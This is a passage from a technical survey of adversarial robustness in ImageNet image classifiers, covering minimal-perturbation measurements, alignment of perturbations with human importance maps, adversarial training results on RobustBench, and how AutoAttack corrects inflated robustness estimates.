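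The search compares the model's answer with the true label. If the model already mislabels a photograph, every budget counts as a success, and the search ends close to its lower limit. Unless the team removed these photographs first, they enter the average as roughly zero, so higher clean accuracy alone raises the average tolerance.

### Accuracy and perturbation tolerance

The rank correlation between clean accuracy and perturbation tolerance was 0.70. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on the two measures, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike the logarithmic law of 2018, it doesn't require the trend to have a particular shape, but it has no slope, so it can't show how much larger the perturbations became.

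The 283 models are not independent, so their correlation of 0.70 is weaker evidence than the same correlation among 283 independent models, which chance could not plausibly produce. The timm models belong to 28 families, and 28 of the models are versions of one transformer, XCiT. Transformers had significantly larger distances than convolutional networks. If they were also more accurate on average, part of the correlation reflects the difference between the two groups rather than a trend within either.

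The most accurate model, at 89.57%, was a version of EVA, a very large transformer pretrained on much more data than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Linsley and colleagues write that its tolerance "rivaled" that of their adversarially trained ResNet-50s, while it was about 22% more accurate. This is the survey's most surprising claim, because adversarial training had raised ResNet-50's half-distortion in *ROBIC* by a factor of at least 17.

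How impressive it is that EVA matched an adversarially trained ResNet-50 depends on which ResNet-50 was used. The paper includes four, trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If these are on the 0 to 1 scale, they range from a quarter of a grey level to 25 levels, so the four networks should differ enormously in robustness. EVA's lead of 22 percentage points in accuracy implies that the ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 68%. Elsewhere the paper compares an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a harmonized one that is 14% more accurate, at 77.2%, which implies an accuracy of about 63% for the first. The two comparisons therefore seem to involve different networks, and EVA may have matched one of the less robust ones. EVA also takes images 336 pixels wide, and a larger input raises the ℓ2 norm by itself.

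### What the checks with other attacks tested

Linsley and colleagues repeated the measurement with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 50 convolutional networks, 50 transformers and 100 of the photographs. The distances from the two attacks had a rank correlation of 0.71 across the models. The two attacks therefore give moderately similar rankings of the models' robustness, but this correlation doesn't show whether the Carlini-Wagner distances grow with accuracy.

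The second correlation doesn't follow from the first. If A correlates with B at r₁ and B correlates with C at r₂, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If the 0.70 correlation also holds for these 100 models, the correlation between accuracy and Carlini-Wagner distance could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 is the natural guess, but the team had the data to compute it and reported only the agreement between the Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent distances.

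The check under the ℓ∞ norm is ambiguous. The main text presents a correlation of 0.72 as a replication of the trend, which implies that it is between accuracy and ℓ∞ distance, but the appendix gives the same number as the correlation between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. If the appendix is right, this is another test of agreement between attacks, and it leaves almost the same range of possible values for the trend as the earlier test. The appendix also plots the ℓ∞ distances and describes them as increasing with accuracy, so the trend probably has the same direction under both norms, but its strength under ℓ∞ is uncertain.

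### Distances without a unit

The paper gives two distances as numbers, 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. Both exceed 10, the largest budget in the search, even though the attack can't produce a perturbation larger than its budget. Either the search range was different for these models or the budgets and distances are on different scales.

The paper mentions a pixel range of 0 to 255 but doesn't state which scale the distances use. Many models also normalise their input by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale), so the distances may be in normalised units. The table converts the two distances to RMS distortion for 224-pixel images under each possible scale.

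| If the distances are on | Harmonized ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the 0 to 255 scale | 0.04 grey levels | 0.06 grey levels |
| the normalised scale | 2.2 grey levels | 3.5 grey levels |
| the 0 to 1 scale | 9.7 grey levels | 15.7 grey levels |

The normalised scale fits best. It would explain how the distances could exceed 10, if the team set budgets on the 0 to 1 scale and measured the changes after normalisation. The first row is hard to believe because Maho and colleagues found a median of 2.56 levels for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.10 to 0.15 for ordinary ones, and a three-step attack should give larger distances than theirs, not smaller. The last row seems too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows an ImageNet photograph in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch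 with a pineapple. If that figure is on the 0 to 1 scale, a distance of 23.95 on the same scale would mean that the network's label typically stayed the same under changes large enough to replace the object.

This is guesswork, and it also matters for comparing models. Each model received images prepared by its own procedure, and these procedures don't all use the same scale. If the team measured distances on each model's own scale, some of the differences between models come from the units.

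Whether the perturbations seem large enough to see also depends on the unit. Linsley and colleagues conclude that attacks on the largest models are becoming detectable by eye, and suggest that scale alone might therefore eventually make attacks harmless. But Benz and colleagues needed only about 0.3 grey levels to fool a large pretrained transformer with 83% accuracy, far too little to see. That perturbation could be several times larger and still be invisible.

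### Where people look and where perturbations fall

The survey's second measurement is where the perturbation falls in the image. Linsley and colleagues argue that a model is not robust just because attacks on it require large perturbations, since people may overlook a change to the background, however large. An attack that has to distort the parts of the picture people use to recognise the object will confuse people too, so it is of little use.

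The data on which parts of an image people use to recognise objects came from ClickMe, an online game that *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) had already used to compare people with networks. The player sees a photograph and marks the regions that seem important for recognising the object. The game copies those regions onto a blank canvas, and a VGG-16 network tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The game produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, in which each pixel's importance is the share of players who marked it. The maps highlight the faces of animals, the wheels and front ends of cars, and the cockpits and wings of aeroplanes.

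For each of their 1,000 photographs, Linsley and colleagues computed the pixel-by-pixel rank correlation between the importance map and the perturbation. A model's adversarial alignment is the average of these correlations. Alignment fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53 across the models. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. EVA's was −0.15, so its perturbations tended to avoid the regions that people had marked. Convolutional networks were better aligned than transformers but tolerated smaller perturbations. Most models had either large minimal perturbations or well-aligned ones, but not both.

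Fel and colleagues had already found a similar decline when they compared ClickMe maps with the gradients of 84 networks. Alignment fell as accuracy rose beyond that of DenseNet-121, and a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy was no better aligned than BagNet-33, with 63%. A perturbation made from three gradient steps is a sum of three gradients, scaled to fit the budget, so it should look much like the gradient at the original photograph. The two studies therefore measured nearly the same thing on different sets of models. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes many more steps, but its alignment scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the three-step attack across the 100 models.

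When Fel and colleagues split the players into two random halves, the halves' maps correlated at only 0.66, so they divided every network's alignment score by that figure. The average of all the maps is little more than a bright patch in the centre, because photographers tend to put the object there, yet it predicted individual maps better than half of the 84 networks did. Some of the decline in alignment could therefore come from newer models' gradients being less concentrated in the centre, whatever the object is.

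Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on gradients. They showed 199 people photographs for 400 milliseconds each, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and asked whether the picture contained an animal. They compared how quickly the accuracy of people and networks rose as more of those pixels were visible. Here too, the more accurate networks resembled people less, and BagNet-33 resembled them most.

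### Training the gradient to match the maps

The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced, trains a network to classify photographs and to have gradients that resemble the ClickMe maps. It minimises

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖₂ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here g is the network's gradient map for a photograph and φ is the human importance map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th level of a pyramid, so the two maps must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, leaving only regions of above-average importance. The cross-entropy term is the ordinary training loss. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

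For example, a four-pixel gradient map of (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so z turns it into (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). Replacing the negative values with zero gives (0, 0, 0, 1.60). If people marked the last two pixels equally and ignored the others, the same steps turn their map into (0, 0, 1, 1). The mismatch is the norm of the difference between the two maps, √(1² + 0.60²), or 1.17. To reduce it, the network has to become more sensitive to the third pixel relative to the fourth.

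A gradient map ten times as large, (10, 20, 30, 60), gives the same mismatch, because the alignment term controls where the gradient is large but not how large it is overall. The first-order distance is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gradient difference, so the term does not directly reward larger distances, and any increase in the perturbations that harmonized models need would be a side effect.

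Linsley and colleagues trained 14 harmonized models on the whole ImageNet training set and applied the alignment term only to photographs that had ClickMe maps.

| Architecture | Versions | Clean accuracy | Alignment with human maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6 | 75.4% to 75.9% | 71.1% to 74.5% |
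| MaxViT-Tiny | 4 | 78.1% to 78.6% | 45.3% to 59.0% |

Versions of the same architecture differ in how heavily the loss weights alignment. For MaxViT-Tiny, raising the weight from 1 to 10 improved alignment by 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. Fel and colleagues report that harmonizing ViT-B/16 raised its alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%.

The harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate than the adversarially trained network, but its tolerance was 14.69, about 61% of the other network's 23.95. The perturbations for harmonized models were better aligned with the ClickMe maps than those for any other model. On a photograph of a monkey, they distorted the face and left the background alone. Training optimizes for something close to this alignment, since the loss matches gradients to the maps and the perturbations consist of gradients, but the result does show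 that the match carries over to validation photographs.

The larger distance is more interesting because the loss doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, and so doesn't directly reward distance. If the distances are on the normalised scale, 14.69 is 2.2 grey levels, about 14 to 22 times the medians that Maho and colleagues found for ordinary ResNet-50s. A gain that large from such a loss would be remarkable, and a thorough minimum-norm attack on the harmonized network would be the obvious way to check it. There is also no evidence yet about harmonized models at the top of the accuracy range, since the best of the 14 reached 78.6% and the team did not harmonize any network pretrained on other datasets.

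### The workshop version

Feng, Linsley and colleagues presented a revised version of the work, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, as a poster at the ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align) in April 2025. Its abstract again reports that models have come to tolerate larger perturbations as they have improved on ImageNet, and that the perturbations have moved further from the features people use.

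The 2023 abstract described perturbations as becoming "more easily detectable", while the 2025 abstract refers only to their norm. The 2025 paper is also more positive about adversarial training. In 2023, the adversarially trained ResNets were a partial exception to the trade-off between tolerance and alignment, with perturbations that affected the background at least as much as the object. In 2025, Feng and colleagues write that both adversarial training and harmonizing significantly increase tolerance and alignment, but that only harmonizing does so without a loss of accuracy.

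The new abstract describes the measurement as a standard "minimum-norm" metric. This could mean the team switched to a dedicated minimum-norm attack, but the three-step attack with binary search also looks for the smallest norm, so the wording alone doesn't show that the distances are closer to the true minimum.

### Does a larger perturbation mean more human-like vision?

People are hard to fool with small changes to a picture, but a larger minimal perturbation does not necessarily mean that a network processes images more like people do. The strong negative link between accuracy and alignment is evidence against this connection in ordinary networks. The evidence is mixed for adversarially trained networks, whose minimal perturbations are much larger.

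Perturbations made for adversarially trained networks do affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), online participants sorted pictures into nine categories. Small perturbations made for ordinary networks hardly changed their answers. When the perturbations were made for networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture at an ℓ2 norm of 30. If that norm is on the 0 to 1 scale, it is about 20 grey levels for a 224-pixel image. Changing people's answers typically took about twice as large a perturbation as changing the networks' answers, and training with a budget of 10 instead of 3 did not noticeably narrow this gap.

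*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues for a general link between robustness and human perception. It considers the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a category such as "bedroom". For people, this set contains pictures of bedrooms, but random samples from CLIP's set look like noise. The paper hypothesizes that networks' sets have far too many dimensions, so almost any image is close to some part of every category's set. It predicts that the sets of more robust networks have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image, and its experiments confirmed both predictions.

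A network could shed most of those surplus inputs and still put the boundary between two categories in a different place from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences. They took four adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, which keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels. For each pair of networks, they generated images on which the two disagree:

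1. Choose two categories, such as "lion" and "race car", and assign one to each network.
2. Generate a batch of images with BigGAN, a network that produces pictures of ImageNet categories from lists of numbers.
3. Score each image by −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car), where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The score is close to zero only if each network is confident of its own category.
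4. Adjust the lists of numbers towards those with the lowest scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

This produced 1,008 images, and 10 people chose between the two categories for each. On the images designed for them, the networks matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no network did clearly better than chance.

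The average is 50% by design, since the two networks always disagree and each human answer matches exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers. No network matched real people's answers nearly that often, so none had category boundaries much closer to people's than the others did.

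For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 adversarially trained models, none of which had been used to make the images. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another no more often than with people, so they did not share a common, non-human way of classifying the images.

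Among these 17 models, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate one.

All 17 had also been adversarially trained, with robust accuracies between 42% and 64% under a 100-step attack, where ordinary networks would score about zero. Reznik and colleagues therefore can't say whether robust networks agree with people more than ordinary ones do. They cite earlier experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label within four grey levels of a training photograph. Their own images, such as one halfway between a lion and a race car,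 lie well outside that range, so the training gives no direct guidance about them.

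## 2018 to 2026: models trained to resist perturbations

The networks that Reznik and colleagues compared with people are robust because of adversarial training, which perturbs the training photographs while the network learns from them. This training enlarges the minimal perturbation far more than any change of architecture or pretraining data. In Maho and colleagues' benchmark, it raised ResNet-50's half-distortion to 2.56 grey levels but greatly reduced its accuracy. Later robust models recovered most of that accuracy and were also more robust.

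### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that any perturbation within a budget ε can cause:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; w) ].

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack on the network as it currently stands. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed photographs that result. In practice a short attack stands in for the exact maximum. Liu and colleagues used three steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels and a step size of two-thirds of the budget, or 2.67 levels. One training step then runs as follows:

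1. Take a batch of photographs and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Move each value by 2.67 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip any change beyond 4 levels or outside the valid range.
3. Do this twice more, each time from the new point.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed photographs with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

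If a pixel value's gradient is positive in the first two rounds and negative in the third, the value rises to 2.67 levels above its original value, then to the limit of 4, and then falls back to 1.33. Because of the three extra gradients, each training step takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation within the budget has an exact solution. A budget of ε can lower the correct category's lead over a rival by up to ε × S, where S is the sum of the absolute differences between the two categories' weights. Suppose the lead is 2 and S is 1,000, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, turns the lead into 2 − 15.7 = −13.7. Ordinary training can lower its loss by doubling all the weights, which doubles the lead to 4. Under adversarial training, the same change raises the loss, because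 S doubles too and the worst-case lead falls to −27.4. To make the worst-case lead positive, training must raise the ratio of the lead to S above ε, and that ratio is the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary with the rival.

### How RobustBench scores a model

Most results since 2020 come from the RobustBench leaderboard or follow its rules. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) limited ImageNet perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255 and chose AutoAttack as the standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, the third is a targeted minimum-norm attack, and the fourth is a black-box attack. The organisers run the test themselves, and if anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, they publish the lower accuracy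 beside their own figure.

They also exclude models whose gradients are zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. These designs often make attacks fail without moving the decision boundary further away.

Liu and colleagues compared one of the earliest robust ImageNet networks, a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, with a plain ResNet-152 that they had trained themselves. The gap between the two depended on the attack. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the denoising network kept 48.8% accuracy and the plain one 49.6%, but under AutoAttack the figures were 41.0% and 46.7%. The ranking also depended on the size of the perturbations. The denoising network had trained on perturbations of up to 16 levels and the plain one on up to 4, and at 8 levels the denoising network was the more accurate of the two.

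### From ResNet-50 to Swin-L

The weakest early results came from methods designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ResNet-50s trained with these methods and found 55.6% clean and 26.2% robust accuracy for one, and 60.0% and 28.6% for the other. In 2020, Salman and colleagues released a collection of robust networks with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, and many later papers use these networks as baselines. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial training to XCiT.

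The table shows the field's progress since then. Liu et al. and Reznik et al. measured the listed models on the same 1,000 validation photographs. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Share of correct labels kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Robustness library (2019) | 26 million | 63.4% | 30.9% | 49% |
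| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues (2020) | 26 million | 65.5% | 36.9% | 56% |
| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues (2022) | 26 million | 74.5% | 43.1% | 58% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues (2022) | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues (2023) | 29 million | 73.4% | 50.1% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues (2023) | 198 million | 78.1% | 60.5% | 77% |
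| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues (2023) | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR (2024) | 197 million | 79.0% | 61.4% | 78% |

The differences among the last three are within sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for robust accuracy on 1,000 images. These images are also slightly easier than average. On larger samples, Mao and colleagues found 72.3% and 41.8% for XCiT-S12, each a point or two lower than on this sample.

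ConvNeXt-T matches XCiT-L12 with just over a quarter of the parameters, so size is only part of the explanation. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for modern architectures. In both ConvNeXts and vision transformers, they also replaced the first step, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This change also made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, although they were trained only on ℓ∞ ones.

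Within a model family, larger models are more robust. Liu and colleagues' ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers reached robust accuracies of 34.1%, 42.2% and 46.7%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) identifies the computation needed to run an attack throughout training as the main obstacle to further progress. Wang also cites gains from larger models on ImageNet and from 50 million extra images on CIFAR-10.

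There is less evidence that extra data helps on ImageNet. Starting adversarial training from a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K made training faster but barely changed robust accuracy, which was 57.4%, compared with 57.3% from scratch. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP's image network lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. These experiments used ordinary pretraining, so they did not test the effect of adversarial training on the larger datasets.

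As of July 2026, the newest models on RobustBench dated from 2024. *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet entry, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. MeanSparse modifies a trained network so that it removes small variations of its internal features around their averages. The network modified here is the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues. The table gives 62.3% for the unmodified version, but that figure was measured on different photographs from the 5,000 that RobustBench uses, so it doesn't show that the unmodified version is more robust.

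The three best models in the table correctly classify more than half of all test images at a budget of 4 levels, so the median minimal perturbation that AutoAttack could find for each is larger than 4 levels. The median for the ResNet-50s is below 4 levels, at least when images misclassified without any perturbation count as zero. Bai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified only 17.8% of images at a quarter of a level, so its median is less than one-fifteenth of Swin-L's.

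### What the robustness costs in accuracy

A robust model with 79% clean accuracy would have looked excellent in 2018 but is mediocre by current standards. *VanillaBench* measures how far 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench fall short of those standards. On average, these models have 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy.

| Year | Mean clean accuracy of that year's robust models | Best standard model so far | Gap in points |
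| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 62.6% | 87.5% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 60.3% | 90.2% | 30.0 |
| 2022 | 72.6% | 91.0% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 75.9% | 91.0% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 77.4% | 91.0% | 13.7 |

The paper's figure captions use a different reference, a standard accuracy of 93.58%. This can't be right given the paper's own data, in which the best standard model has 91.00% accuracy and the median of the top ten is 89.85%. The captions also give ranges of 50 to 84% for clean accuracy and 26 to 64% for robust accuracy, but the tables imply that clean accuracy ranges from 52.9% to 81.5% and that robust accuracy is at most 62.1%.

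CoCa's 91.00% on ImageNet is a poor baseline for measuring how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because CoCa learned from images paired with text, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. To correct for this, *VanillaBench* provides a second set of reference models meant to exclude those trained on extra data. But the best ImageNet accuracy in that set is also 91.00%, so the set seems to still include CoCa.

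Comparing models of the same architecture is more informative. The robust models trail their standard counterparts by 8.5 points on average and by 20.5 at worst, and only one of the 30 beats its counterpart, by 0.39 points. The baselines come from published weights and papers, so they match the robust models in architecture but not in training. For ResNets, *VanillaBench* uses torchvision's original weights. The gap for a robust ResNet-50 would be more than 4.7 points wider against weights from PyTorch's later recipe. The older weights are probably the fairer baseline for robust networks trained with equally simple recipes.

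*VanillaBench* also attributes at least one result to the wrong model. It credits the highest clean accuracy, 81.5%, to a ConvNeXt-B by Singh and colleagues, but Reznik and colleagues measured 77.1% for that model, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The 81.5% may belong to MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. If so, part of the accuracy of the most accurate "robust" model comes from a network that was never adversarially trained.

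Liu and colleagues compare models on a single benchmark. The clean accuracies in this table come from all 50,000 validation images, and the robust accuracies come from their sample of 1,000.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Cost in points | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 | 34.1% |
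| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 6.7 | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 60.1% |

With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the standard ViT-B is 11.2 points more accurate than the robust one, so the small gap measured without that pretraining is misleading.

### Why both accuracies rose although each model pays a price

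Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The correlation between them is 0.82 across the 21 robust models that Reznik and colleagues list, compared with about 0.1 across the 20 models without adversarial training that Shao and colleagues tested. Some of the correlation among the robust models is arithmetic, since an image that a model already mislabels can't count towards robust accuracy. But the share of correct labels that survive the attack also grew, from about half to more than three quarters.

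Robust training lowers a given architecture's clean accuracy relative to standard training. The clean accuracy of robust models has still risen over the years, across successive architectures and training recipes aimed at the same budget of 4 levels. From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-L, the clean accuracy of Liu and colleagues' robust models rose by 12.0 points. Standard training gained 8.4 points from the same change of architecture, and the other 3.6 points came from a narrower gap between standard and robust training.

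Better training recipes can also improve both clean and robust accuracy on a fixed architecture. Liu and colleagues began with a plain adversarially trained Swin-S, at 73.9% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy. Adding RandAugment raised these to 74.5% and 49.7%, Mixup then raised them to 76.4% and 54.9%, and label smoothing and weight averaging brought them to 76.6% and 55.6%. They attribute most of the gain to reduced overfitting, a severe problem in adversarial training. The plain version was evidently some way from any limit where improving one kind of accuracy requires sacrificing the other.

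Some choices do trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation modules, a common way to improve convolutional networks, to a robust ResNet-101. Clean accuracy rose from 69.5% to 71.1%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.0% to 37.2%. Among the Swin-Bs in Reznik and colleagues' list, one has 79.1% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy, and another has 77.6% and 57.7%. A third, from 2022, is worse than either on both measures, at 75.3% and 38.8%. A leaderboard built up over several years contains many newer models that are better than older ones on both measures, so the two accuracies rise together across the leaderboard even if the best models of any one year face a trade-off.

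### A larger training budget costs more accuracy

RobustBench keeps the perturbation budget constant, so it can't show how clean accuracy changes with the budget. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared networks trained with several ℓ2 budgets, some their own and some from Salman and colleagues. These are the networks' clean accuracies on all 1,000 categories, with budgets on the 0 to 1 scale and the equivalent RMS distortion in brackets.

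| Architecture | No budget | 0.25 (0.16 levels) | 0.5 (0.33) | 1 (0.66) | 3 (1.97) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 67.4% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 76.2% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| VGG-16 | 73.7% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 66.3% | 56.8% |

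Accuracy falls with each increase in budget for all five architectures in the table. The table omits two others that have gaps in their results. Each of these also has one value far out of line, which looks like the result of a failed training run. DenseNet-161, for example, has 60.1% accuracy at a budget of 1 but 66.1% at 3.

Larger ResNets lose less accuracy. At the largest perturbation budget, ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points, while the widest ResNet, which has 19 times as many parameters, loses 8.2. VGG-16 is also a large network but loses 16.9 points, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the loss.

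The number of categories seems to matter too. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the training on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where a budget of 0.25 barely reduced accuracy for three of four architectures. ResNet-50 gained 0.3 points. Perhaps small perturbations can erase mostly the distinctions between similar categories, and a subset contains fewer similar categories, but nobody has tested this here.

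On the full dataset, training at the smallest budget, an ℓ2 norm of 0.25, still made ResNet-50 much more robust and lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.7 points. Under attack at that norm, the standard model kept 26.0% accuracy and the robustly trained one kept 67.4%. If accuracy falls exponentially with distortion, as Maho and colleagues found, these figures imply half-distortions of about 0.11 and 1.2 grey levels. The first is close to the 0.10 that they measured directly for torchvision's ResNet-50. The second is a rough extrapolation, because the attack reduced the robust model's accuracy by only about a tenth.

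The robust accuracies for the larger budgets can't be used for the same calculation. Of two networks trained at a budget of 3, ResNet-50 lost 3 points of accuracy under attack and Wide ResNet-50-4 lost 24, which suggests that the attacks differed in size.

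## 2020 to 2026: how close the measurements come to the true minimum

Every distance in the surveys is an upper bound on the true minimum. Some networks are harder to attack for reasons unrelated to the distance to their boundaries, so attacks can overestimate the minimum more for some networks than for others, which distorts comparisons between them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 networks that earlier papers had presented as robust. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

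### How a weak attack inflates a distance

Many attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for an image with true label c is

(p_c − 1)∇f_c + Σ p_k ∇f_k, summed over every other category k,

where f_k is the logit of category k and p_k its probability. If the network is almost certain of c, every coefficient is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes.

Suppose there are two categories and the correct one's logit is higher by 12. The other category has a probability of e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, so the gradient of the loss is tiny, but an attack that uses only the gradient's direction can still follow it. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves every label and every minimal perturbation unchanged, but the difference is now 120 and the other category's probability is about 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and an attack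 that starts at the photograph never moves. The attack fails at every budget, so a binary search over budgets keeps raising the budget.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that behaves much like this. With an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 grey levels, an attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack also gave a much more accurate result.

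Too few steps also inflate the measured distance, which is a concern for the three-step attack in the 283-model survey. But more steps don't always help. When Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps of fixed length, the loss tended to level off early at a poor value. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) had already reported such overestimates, using an attack that doesn't rely on gradient descent. That attack matched projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack on some networks and did significantly better on others.

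### AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack use Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step length as it runs. The step length starts at twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks whether to halve it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if a whole interval at the same step length produced no new highest loss. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

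One Auto-PGD run uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted variant of the difference of logits ratio,

−(f_c − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the correct category has a logit of 12 and the next two have 8 and 4, the ratio is −(12 − 8)/(12 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −40/80, which is still −0.5, so rescaling the logits doesn't shrink the gradient.

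The other two attacks, included for networks on which projected gradient descent fails, are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 network that obscures its gradients, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Square Attack was far weaker on an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 63.4% clean accuracy. The table gives that network's robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels.

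| Attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original evaluation | 33.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio, any wrong label | 32.0% |
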